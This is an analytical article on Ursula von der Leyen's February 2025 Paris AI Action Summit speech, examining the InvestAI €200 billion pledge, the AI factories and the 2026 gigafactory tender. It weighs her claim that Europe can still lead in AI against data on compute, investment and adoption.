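# Von der Leyen's Paris speech of February 2025: the AI race, InvestAI and AI gigafactories

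## The Paris summit and the speech in outline

On 11 February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, spoke at the closing session of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) in Paris. She argued that Europe could still lead in AI, and she announced InvestAI, a Commission initiative that aims to generate €200 billion of public and private investment in AI in Europe. Part of the money is for AI gigafactories, computing centres about four times the size of those the EU was already supporting. The recording of the speech lasts 11 minutes and 48 seconds (European Commission, 2025). Two months later the European Commission published its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), a programme for computing power, data, skills and rules, in which it attributes the vision behind the plan to the Paris speech.

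The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the governments of the member states amend and adopt. It also runs the EU's spending programmes, such as Horizon Europe, which pays for research, and Digital Europe, which pays for supercomputers among other things. Its President sets its direction but cannot commit national budgets or the money of companies and investors. So when a Commission President announces a very large sum, much of it is usually a forecast of what others will decide to spend.

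In a press release the same day, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the European Commission explained that its own first contribution to InvestAI would come from existing EU programmes. It added that member states "can also contribute" from the regional development money that the EU budget sets aside for them, though they don't have to.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

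Paris was the third summit in a series. The United Kingdom convened the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its subject was narrow. According to the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023*, governments, AI companies and researchers were to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and how countries could reduce them together. On the first day 28 countries and the EU agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, and the UK government (2023) emphasised that both the United States and China were among them. The declaration acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Meyer (2023) pointed out in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* that it contained few firm commitments, though he still thought it a promising start.

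South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024 (Kumar, *French-Indian tango over the future of AI*, 2025). France hosted the third on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was much bigger than the Bletchley Park summit. Participants came from over 100 countries, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement.

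The organisers had also replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name. USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a briefing from a US-Indian business association, treats this as a sign of a larger shift in tone, from reducing risks towards opportunity. The agenda supports that reading. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety had been the whole subject of the first summit, but here it was only part of the "trust" theme. Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a law firm summary, gives that theme's aim as building trust on the basis of a scientific consensus about safety and security.

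The Commission went to Paris with a similar aim. The European Commission's notice *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné attend* (2025), published four days before the speech, described the purpose as a global consensus on an ethical approach to AI that would also let innovation flourish.

### The weeks before the speech

Two events in January 2025 formed the background to the summit. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Anyone could download it, and it performed nearly as well as the best model that the American company OpenAI then offered to the public. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the underlying model on only about 2,000 chips. On 21 January OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres in the United States over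 four years.

Europe feared it was late. Stargate suggested that a place among the leaders would cost hundreds of billions, while DeepSeek's model suggested that a capable newcomer might get close for far less. Von der Leyen mentioned neither by name in Paris, but her speech drew on both ideas when she said that the lead was still open and asked for a great deal of money.

On 29 January the Commission presented its Competitiveness Compass, an economic strategy for the EU whose main theme was simpler rules for business. The Compass also contained the plan to invest in AI gigafactories, as the Commission acknowledged in its April action plan. The Paris speech added the fund to pay for them.

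On the eve of the summit, President Emmanuel Macron said that private investors would put €109 billion into AI projects in France, and compared the plan with Stargate (Bortoletto 2025, *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence*). *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the think tank CSIS, describes the sum as commitments to invest over the next few years. Before von der Leyen spoke, Macron also promised simpler rules and told the audience that Europe needed to "resynchronize with the rest of the world".

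### Some terms

*Compute* is the computing power needed to train AI models on data, adapt them to particular tasks, test them, and run them each time someone uses them. Most of it comes from *AI accelerators*, specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The Commission calls them "AI processors" or "AI chips" in its documents. People often give the size of a computing centre as a number of accelerators, which is a convenient but rough measure because a new chip does far more work than one from a few years earlier.

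A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, by Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown, quotes the similar definition that the British government used for the Bletchley Park summit: "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the best of the day. The definition is relative, so a model can fall behind the frontier without getting any worse.

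The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (*EuroHPC*) is the body through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers and share them among users. It was founded in 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. The Commission, 37 participating states and three private members sit on its board, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026).

An *AI factory* is a centre built around a public supercomputer suited to AI, with data, training courses and staff who help companies and researchers build and use models. Start-ups and smaller firms can apply for free computing time and support. An *AI gigafactory* is a much larger, industry-led centre. The Commission announced that each would have about 100,000 accelerators.

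The *AI Act*, the EU's law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The first, a ban on a short list of practices, began to apply on 2 February 2025. Europalov's *EUs handlingsplan for kunstig intelligens i Europa*, an entry in a Norwegian register of EU law, records that the Commission published guidelines on these prohibited practices on 4 February. The Act had therefore only just begun to apply when von der Leyen promised less red tape in Paris, a week after the guidelines were published.

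### What she said, in order

The Commission published the speech as SPEECH/25/471, marked "check against delivery", the usual warning to journalists that the speaker may have departed from the script. Von der Leyen made small changes that did not alter the sense. The race is "far from over" in the published text and "far from being over" in Reuters' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*. Reuters also quotes a line about start-ups training their models on EU supercomputers that is not in the script.

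Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, began by calling Paris "the third Summit on AI safety", despite its new name. She said past summits had laid the groundwork for safety and this one was for action. She then disagreed with the complaint that Europe is late to the AI race, saying that the race had only begun and that Europe could lead it by putting AI to work in industry. Europe needed its own approach, she said, one that was strong in complex industrial uses, cooperative across borders, and friendly to open source. Public supercomputers would serve start-ups and scientists through AI factories, and gigafactories would take the idea further, on the model of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where scientists from many countries share one giant machine. She included a few sentences on safety in this passage on infrastructure.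 She said that AI needs people's confidence and has to be safe, that the AI Act provides one set of rules in place of 27, and that safety is in the interest of business, but that the rules had to become easier and she would cut red tape. She then described the funding, €150 billion in pledges from industry and €50 billion through InvestAI. She ended with the Global South, the poorer countries that she hoped would share in the benefits, and with support for a new AI foundation that the summit was launching that day.

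### Twelve AI factories

Von der Leyen said that within a few months "we have set up a record of 12 AI factories". She said the EU was investing €10 billion in them, and that this was "not a promise" but already happening.

The figure of twelve AI Factories was wrong at the time of the speech, because the European Commission had announced only seven. It had invited proposals on 10 September 2024 with *EU boosts European AI developers with the AI Factories call for proposals* (2024), and on 10 December it announced the first seven sites, in Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden. In its press release on the day of the speech, the Commission wrote that it had announced seven and would "soon announce the next five", which would explain the figure. The second round, on 12 March 2025, added six sites, for a total of thirteen.

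"Set up" was also generous, since EuroHPC had only selected proposals by February. In its April plan, the European Commission still listed the launch of procurement for the first new AI factory supercomputers as a task for the second or third quarter of 2025. Several of the chosen hosts already ran powerful EuroHPC machines, and companies could apply for time on them. Even so, the wording in the press release of 11 February, "being set up right now", is fairer than the wording in the speech.

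The Commission has described the €10 billion in different ways. In the speech, it is an investment in the twelve factories. In the press release, it is existing support for AI factories, financed jointly by the EU and the member states. In the April plan, it is the overall investment in "supercomputing infrastructures and AI Factories" from 2021 to 2027. This last description is the most precise, and it covers much more than AI factories. The period starts in 2021, but the legal change that allowed EuroHPC to set up AI factories took effect only in July 2024.

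By Agence Europe's figures, the AI factories themselves account for about a quarter of the €10 billion. Its article *EU launches first "AI Factories" to accelerate innovation and development in Europe* gives €1.5 billion for the first seven, half from the EU and half from the participating countries. *EU boosts its artificial intelligence development capacity through new AI factories*, also from Agence Europe, gives about €485 million in EU and national money for the next six, which brings the total for thirteen sites to just under €2 billion. After a third round in October 2025, the total had reached €2.6 billion, according to the agency's *Six new AI factories added to Europe's artificial intelligence development network* (2025). However, the European Commission's undated web page *AI Continent Action Plan* still gives €10 billion as the budget of the AI factories alone.

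Von der Leyen also called the €10 billion the largest public investment in AI in the world and said it would unlock more than ten times as much private investment. Neither the speech nor the press release compares the sum with other governments' spending, or explains where the multiple of ten comes from or when the private money should arrive. The first claim may be right, but it is much harder to believe if the figure is €2.6 billion. The second is a forecast of more than €100 billion, made alongside the assurance that none of this was a promise.

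The speech was roughly right about the programme's scale, but its wording made the programme sound further along than it was. By October 2025 EuroHPC had selected 19 sites, well above the twelve in the speech (EuroHPC JU, 2025). By the start of December 2026 EuroHPC JU's page for applicants, *AI Factories*, listed all 19 as established, along with 13 "antennas", which give users in other countries remote access to a factory's machine. The timetable slipped, however. In April 2025 the Commission expected every factory it had selected to be fully operational by the end of that year, but in March 2026 EuroHPC JU described the factories and antennas as "gradually operational 2026".

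Von der Leyen said, correctly, that Europe has some of the world's fastest public supercomputers. The German machine JUPITER came fifth in the world ranking of November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But private companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, as the think tank interface observes in a study of the first thirteen AI factories, so a high place among public machines is weak evidence of Europe's share of the total.

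Von der Leyen's stated goal was that every company, not only the big ones, should get the compute it needs. In the same study, interface found that universities and research institutes dominate the groups behind the factories, and only two of the thirteen had no such partner. This suits public research, but interface warns that industry's limited role may put off the start-ups and smaller firms that the EU hopes to attract.

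The AI factories are also limited by their size, as the largest are to have about 25,000 accelerators each. The European Commission considered that enough to help develop the models of early 2025, but it argued that gigafactories were needed because leading the next wave would take far more computing power.

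## The claim that "the AI race is far from over"

The argument that Europe can still lead takes up one paragraph of the speech and part of the next. Its steps are:

1. The frontier of AI keeps moving.
2. Leadership is therefore still open.
3. Industry has only just begun to adopt AI.
4. Europe's strengths (industrial data and know-how, cooperation across countries, open source) suit adoption.
5. So Europe can still lead.

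"Race" here covers both building the best frontier models and using AI in factories, hospitals and offices, regardless of who built it. Von der Leyen moved from the first to the second in a few sentences. She said that global leadership was "still up for grabs" and that the whole world of adoption lay "behind the frontier" and should be Europe's focus.

A country can do well at adopting AI and badly at developing models, or the reverse. Denmark has no developer of frontier models, yet a larger share of firms use AI there than in any other EU country. Model rankings therefore can't refute what she said about adoption. Nor would a rise in adoption show that Europe is catching up in developing models.

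### Building the best models

The frontier has kept moving. In 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, consulted more than 100 experts. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), they judged that the best models, which had struggled with simple tasks about three years earlier, were now almost too capable for the available tests to measure.

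A moving frontier gives Europe a chance to lead only if Europe moves faster than the leaders, and so far it has not gained on them. Its best-known developer is the French company Mistral, which released a preview of its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 38 on its index of model ability. That made it the best model from outside the United States and China, as Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, but it ranked behind models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Mistral slightly overstates the model's standing in describing it as competitive with the strongest open models in the world. According to LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026), an article in the French trade press, Large 4 comes close to the big Chinese models but cannot rival those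 of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The same ranking gives von der Leyen's claim some support. Few people would have listed Xiaomi, which made its name with phones, among the leading AI developers in February 2025. Its place in the ranking shows that newcomers can still climb, although Xiaomi is not European.

Compute is a bigger obstacle. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Europe and the rest of the world share the remainder. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, puts Europe's current share at roughly 5%, compared with the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, so Europe's share may not have fallen, but neither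 suggests that Europe is catching up.

Europe is weakest in the specialised machines that AI needs, and does better in data centres generally. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), a staff document of 3 June 2026 that accompanied a proposed law on cloud computing and AI, puts the EU's share of the world's installed data-centre capacity at 20% and the United States' share at 42%.

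The gap in private investment is similar. The United States receives most private AI investment, according to *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in July. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025, according to the European Commission, while OVHcloud, one of Europe's larger cloud companies, had capital spending of €361 million in its whole financial year. The Commission also cites a projection of $335 billion for the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2025, which is more than InvestAI aims to mobilise in total.

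### Putting AI to use

Von der Leyen was right that adoption had barely begun. In 2024 only 13.5% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI. The share reached 20% in 2025, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reported by the Bulgarian news agency BTA in *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI*. It had been 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, so it rose by more percentage points from 2024 to 2025 than from 2021 to 2024.

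Adoption varied widely between countries, with 42% of firms using AI in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. The survey counts any firm that uses at least one AI technology, so an office that summarises its emails with a chatbot counts the same as a factory that has reorganised production. It doesn't separately measure the "complex applications" that von der Leyen named as a European speciality.

These figures also do not show whether Europe is ahead of other regions in AI adoption. The US Census Bureau includes firms with fewer than ten employees in its regular business survey and asks about use in the previous two weeks, so its results cannot be compared directly with Eurostat's. Determining whether Europe leads or trails would require asking the same question of the same kinds of firms on each continent.

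Industrial data is the most plausible of the strengths that were supposed to carry Europe forward. The European Commission's staff write that European providers "might still find opportunities" in specialised services for particular industries, where it helps to be close to the customer and to guarantee where data stays.

Cooperation looks weaker. The same document describes how European cloud companies failed to pool their resources as the market grew. Some became partners of the large American providers, some stayed in one region, and others specialised in a single layer of the business. The document contrasts this with mobile telephony, where the common GSM standard let networks of smaller suppliers work together across Europe. Scientific collaboration, von der Leyen's own example, may well be strong, but it hasn't produced that kind of commercial cooperation in the cloud.

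Open source is a European strength, though hardly a distinctive one. At the end of October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Large 4, so others can run it on their own machines. But Chinese companies offer stronger open models, and a German manufacturer that wants one has no technical reason to prefer Mistral's.

### Why an adoption plan includes training centres

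The speech's largest project, a set of gigafactories "to train very large models", was an odd choice if Europe should focus on using AI. Most firms adopt AI by using or adapting a model that somebody else has trained. They need compute to run it, often close to their customers so that answers arrive quickly. The European Commission's staff concede in a footnote that AI factories and gigafactories "do not address the need for more decentralised computing capacity".

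At a meeting of European leaders and companies in Paris the day before, von der Leyen had come closer to explaining the claim. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, she said that start-ups needed resources to grow, that Europe was "far from widespread adoption", and that it wanted to be able to "host frontier innovation". She said gigafactories would keep computing power from becoming "a monopoly of a few" and that hospitals, for example, could safely train models on their own images and genetic data.

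The hospital example connects training with adoption, but a specialised medical model rarely needs close to 100,000 accelerators. A centre of that size makes sense mainly for frontier models, so the plan enters Europe in both races, despite what the speech said about focus. A good reason to do so, which she gave in neither speech, is that if Europe can't build the models it adopts, it will depend on the companies that build them.

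### The case for her view

The strongest argument for von der Leyen's claim is that the race to build models may matter less than it seems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI is transformative, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society more than progress in capabilities does. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out a version of this view two months after the Paris summit in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI with electricity and the internet.

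If they are right, a lead of some months in models counts for little, because it can take a firm years to retrain staff, reorganise work and settle who is responsible when the system makes a mistake. The countries that reorganise well then get most of the benefit. Eurostat's data on what holds European firms back are consistent with this. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives the main barriers as a lack of technical expertise, concerns about data privacy and legal uncertainty. A better model might ease the lack of expertise but would do little about the other two.

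Firms may not need the best model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one open model matched Grok 4, a leading American model, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On the day of the speech, Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told Khatsenkova (2025), in *European start-ups confident AI race not lost to the US and China*, that there was still plenty for smaller companies to do.

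This is a good argument that the adoption race is open, but a much weaker one that Europe will win it. Slow organisational change gives everyone more time, including American and Chinese firms, and Kapoor and his colleagues offer no reason to expect Europeans to change faster. The gap in adoption between Denmark and Romania suggests that some European countries will change faster and others won't.

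### The case against it

However, the lead in models may compound. Good models bring in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute helps to build better models. Epoch AI found that Anthropic and OpenAI have grown fast enough to expand their compute more quickly than the world as a whole. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of those two companies' AI revenue. Ownership of compute is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 63% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, wrote in May 2026 that the gap between frontier systems and the next-best alternatives was widening.

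Compounding has limits because, as Epoch AI points out, once the top laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production, and that could slow them down. Chinese developers have also stayed fairly close despite having a small share of the compute. Still, the experts the AI Office consulted called models below the frontier an "imperfect substitute" and warned that the next one to two years could be decisive for Europe. Their report isn't the Commission's official position, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the race has only just begun.

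The other objection is that Europe may adopt AI widely but depend on American companies for it. Most customers want the proprietary American models, which run mainly on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. More adoption therefore brings more business to those clouds, a feedback loop that Tech Policy Press' *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* describes. Even the "sovereign" version of OpenAI's service offered by the German company SAP runs on Microsoft's cloud.

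The European Commission's staff reached a similar conclusion in a June 2026 document. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. The Associated Press quoted the staff's forecast that "European businesses and public authorities will continue to rely on US AI providers". The staff also warned that this dependence would expose data to foreign governments and put services at risk of interruption. They were arguing for a new law and so had reason to stress the problem, but they could point to the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to a service after the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor.

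The risk may already extend to AI models. DigiconAsia, a regional technology site, reported that on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered an AI company to cut foreign nationals off from its best models. By October, Mistral was pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. An open model helps because no supplier can take back a model that a firm has already downloaded. That protection doesn't extend to chips, and the companies that have offered to supply the gigafactories, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, are all American, as Shelton (2026) noted in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*.

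Some Europeans think dependence is worth accepting. Fabian Westerheide, a German AI expert, told Khatsenkova that European entrepreneurs should work with American technology and share the revenue, since Europe would fail on its own. That could work well as long as access is secure, but it isn't the kind of leadership von der Leyen described.

### What could prove her wrong

Very little could disprove von der Leyen's claim that the AI race is "far from over". It has no date or finish line, so it stays true for as long as anybody is still developing AI. When she said "Europe can truly lead", she claimed only that leading was possible. It would be even harder to show that Europe had failed to become "one of the leading AI continents", because there are so few continents that third place might be enough. The only forecast with a date in that part of the speech was that models might approach human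 reasoning within a year, and she attributed it to others.

Two of her factual premises were correct, that the frontier was moving and that few firms had adopted AI. Her claim that leadership was "up for grabs" cannot be tested without a deadline, and she did not set one. If it meant that a European developer could reach the top by the end of 2026, it has proved wrong.

The EU's official target for adoption is a poor test of the claim. The target is for 75% of businesses to use cloud services, AI or big data by 2030, and nearly 53% already used the cloud in 2025, so the EU could meet it with little further use of AI. Europe's share of compute is a better test. Europe 2031 projects that this share will rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to slightly above 5% by 2031, if most of the announced data centres get built. The Commission also aims to double European cloud providers' share of their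 home market to 30%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Progress towards that aim would test whether Europe is becoming less dependent.

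## InvestAI and the gigafactories: the sums and what became of them

InvestAI was the Commission's plan to fix Europe's shortage of compute. It aimed to mobilise €200 billion, of which investors and companies had pledged €150 billion. Von der Leyen called the other €50 billion a "top up". In EU finance, to mobilise means to bring about investment from all sources. If a public fund puts €1 million into a company and private investors add €9 million, the fund has mobilised €10 million.

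InvestAI aims to mobilise €200 billion. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that it "had reached" that sum, but neither the Commission nor the investors have published a figure for the money invested so far. In May 2026, the entry *InvestAI* (2026) in the OECD's database of AI policies still described the €200 billion as something to be mobilised.

### The €150 billion from investors

The larger part came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral. The American venture capital firm General Catalyst leads the group, which launched the day before the speech. According to Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’*, the €150 billion was to come over five years from more than 20 investment firms, including Blackstone, KKR, EQT and General Catalyst. Most of the companies in the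 group were not offering money themselves.

The offer was not binding. The firms "stand ready" to invest when Europe creates a "competition-driven AI framework" with viable opportunities, and they judge whether it has done so. The €150 billion also includes "previously raised funds", which the firms would have had to invest somewhere anyway. Von der Leyen mentioned neither the condition nor the five-year period. Fortune (2025) was closer to the original when it reported that investors had "earmarked" the money.

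Nobody outside the group can tell how much of the €150 billion has arrived. Communications of the ACM asked EU officials several times about progress in finding contributors, according to its article *Can EU’s €200B InvestAI Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap*. The officials declined to talk, and a spokesperson referred to the Champions' pledge. The Champions also declined an interview, but wrote that the investors "stand ready to activate" the money.

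The best indirect evidence is venture capital funding for European AI companies, which came to about $17.5 billion in 2025, up from a little over $10 billion the year before, according to Tech Policy Press' *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race*. The pledge works out at €30 billion a year, roughly twice the 2025 total. The comparison is loose, because firms like Blackstone also buy data centres and established companies. Tech Policy Press also asks whether the pledge adds anything to money already going to European AI, which can't be determined without a list of investments and a baseline to compare them with.

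### The €50 billion from the Commission

Von der Leyen did not say where the other €50 billion would come from. The Commission's first contribution was to come from the existing programmes Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU, the last of which uses EU guarantees to attract investment. The press release gave no amounts or timetable and did not make clear whether the €50 billion included the €10 billion already set aside for supercomputers and AI factories.

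EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU money in the JU's budget at €4.1 billion, including €2.1 billion from Digital Europe and €1.7 billion from Horizon Europe. That is about 8% of the €50 billion "top up", so most of the rest would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from national budgets, public banks or private partners. If private partners contribute, even the €50 billion is not all public money.

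Public money is also hard to trace. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, points out in *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* that the published data on InvestEU and similar schemes often omit the final recipients, on grounds of commercial confidentiality or security. The European Court of Auditors had raised the problem in a 2024 report, and the Commission rejected its recommendation.

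### The €20 billion fund

The fund for gigafactories is in the press release but not in the text of the speech. The European Commission described it as "layered", with shares that carry different risks and returns, and said that the EU budget would "derisk" the investment of others. In such funds, public money usually absorbs losses first. If the EU held €4 billion of a €20 billion fund on those terms, the fund could lose a fifth of its value before private investors lost anything. They would accept a lower return in exchange, and the protection would attract some who would not otherwise invest.

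The fund has been slow to take shape. When EuroHPC opened the competition to build gigafactories in July 2026, almost a year and a half after the speech, it asked bidders how they would close any gap in their finances, "including anticipated support from the InvestAI Facility". Bidders could include InvestAI support in their plans, but it was not yet guaranteed.

In February 2025, €20 billion was the size of a European fund, partly backed by the EU budget. The announcements of July 2026 use the same figure for the private investment that the Commission hopes to attract.

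### What a gigafactory is

Unlike an AI factory, a gigafactory is a business that a private consortium builds and runs, with EuroHPC as one of its customers. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require three to four times the computing capacity of JUPITER, the most powerful machine in the AI factory network.

The gigafactories' purpose has widened since the speech, which presented them as places for training models. EuroHPC now wants them to handle everything from development to large-scale inference, which means running finished models for users. Of the computing time that public bodies buy at first, 40 to 50% is for ready-made AI services, such as models a town hall or small firm can use without its own experts. This brings the plan closer to the speech's emphasis on adoption.

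The comparison with CERN, which the Commission repeated in its press release, is accurate in one respect, since CERN and the gigafactories both pool money for equipment that few institutions could afford alone. But governments pay for CERN's accelerator and physicists compete to use it on scientific merit, whereas private owners will finance the gigafactories and sell most of the computing time. Von der Leyen conceded the day before the speech that "there are differences", because the private sector had to be fully involved.

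Even a public project that needs a whole gigafactory for a large training run has no firm right to it. The operator has to make room only "on a best-efforts basis". The AI factories, whose machines are public, are more like CERN than the gigafactories are.

### From four sites to seven

In February 2025 the Commission planned four gigafactories. In April EuroHPC invited non-binding expressions of interest from those who might build one. It received 76, for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). Together they indicated more than €230 billion of investment, more than the whole of InvestAI. Von der Leyen called the response "overwhelming" that September, though an expression of interest takes little effort to submit.

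In December 2025, a memorandum between the Commission and the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, set the number of gigafactories at up to five. EuroHPC had no legal power to support gigafactories until Regulation (EU) 2026/150 gave it that power from 20 January 2026. On 30 July, EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven.

The minimum size of a gigafactory fell as the number of sites rose. In July 2025 EuroHPC JU described a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced processors. A year later the minimum was 75,000, and this figure was no longer a count of physical chips.

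### Buying time in advance

The regulation allowed the EU to support gigafactories either by paying part of the cost of the computing equipment or by promising to buy computing time worth the same amount. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the tender uses the second method.

The consortium raises the money and builds the site. Once the site passes a technical audit and EuroHPC accepts it, the EU and the participating countries pay for their share of computing time in instalments over five years. EuroHPC calls these governments and the EU "anchor customers", large early buyers whose contracts make it easier for the owner to borrow. EU payments can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match them, so public buyers cover about a third of that cost.

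This protects taxpayers if a site is late or never opens, but it helps the consortium less, because the consortium has to raise all the capital years before the last public payment arrives. It also makes the headline sum misleading. Under this method the public money is income for the operator, so if the sites cost €30 billion to build, private investors and lenders have to raise all of it first, although the Commission presents the plan as up to €10 billion of public money plus at least €20 billion of private money.

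Public buyers also take a risk on prices, because computing tends to get cheaper. For the expansion phase, EuroHPC will adjust 80% of the original price for inflation and for the market price of AI computing, and leave 20% unchanged. If the market price halved while general prices rose by 5%, the public price would fall to 62% of the original (0.8 × 1.05 × 0.5 + 0.2), so public buyers would get most but not all of the reduction.

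### The 2026 tender in numbers

EuroHPC split the tender into two lots. The table gives the minimum sizes and the maximum EU contributions for each site.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Accelerators in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Accelerators in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
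| Further EU money in phase 2 | €400 million | €800 million |
| Participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
| Current deadline | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Eight more countries, including Sweden, Ireland and Estonia, contribute to Lot 1, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. France immediately promised to order €100 million of computing time from a site in the country.

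Of the €30 billion in the headlines, only the phase 1 money is firm, including about €2 billion of public money. The EU is to provide €1 billion, with €100 million for each of four sites and €200 million for each of three, and national governments have to add at least as much. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the budget from 2028, which member states have yet to agree.

The 17% limit could reduce the EU's share further. To receive the full €1 billion, a Lot 2 site would need about €5.9 billion of computing equipment, while EuroHPC estimates that an entire gigafactory would cost "at least" €4–5 billion.

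The phase 2 minimums add up to 600,000 accelerators, at about €50,000 each. Some reports have the total wrong because they give 100,000 for every site, a figure that applies only to the three large ones. The Associated Press made this mistake, and so did Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, a report for the technology site The Next Web.

EuroHPC counts accelerators in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It gives the H100 a score of 1 and scores other chips relative to it, based on their memory and their speed at several kinds of calculation. Nvidia's Vera Rubin scores 7.26, so about 13,800 of them would count as 100,000 accelerators. In February 2025 the Commission had promised around 100,000 "last-generation" chips per site, by which it presumably meant the latest. Nvidia's B200, which was new then, scores 3.20, so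 100,000 of them would count as 320,000. If the B200 is taken as the promised chip, the minimum for a large site is less than a third of what the Commission announced.

The real sites could well be larger than the minimum. An AMD chip in EuroHPC's list draws up to 2.5 kilowatts and scores 6.80. A large site could meet its minimum with about 14,700 of these, which would draw some 37 megawatts. Even if the other equipment doubled that, about half of the required 150 megawatts would be left over. EuroHPC also gives bidders extra points for exceeding the minimum, up to 200,000 equivalents in Lot 2, though they get no extra EU money for it.

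### Deadlines and bids

Bids for both lots were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the date to 3 December after no offers had come in, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers by then is only weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days.

The second delay came on 5 November, when EuroHPC moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The Lot 2 deadline stayed at 3 December. For technical reasons, anyone who had already submitted a bid for either lot had to submit it again. Two days after the Lot 2 deadline, there was no public count of the bids.

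Some bidders had announced their plans. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the computing companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy storage firm Skeleton formed a consortium in November. They would spread their computers across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (Evertiq, 2026). The rules allow this if at least one site reaches 75,000 accelerators.

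Portugal planned a Lot 2 bid at the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public purchases that EuroHPC would match. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) quotes Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce as saying that German investors were watching but worried about bureaucracy. The speech had promised less red tape, but the tender specifications run to 133 pages, which gives the complaint some weight.

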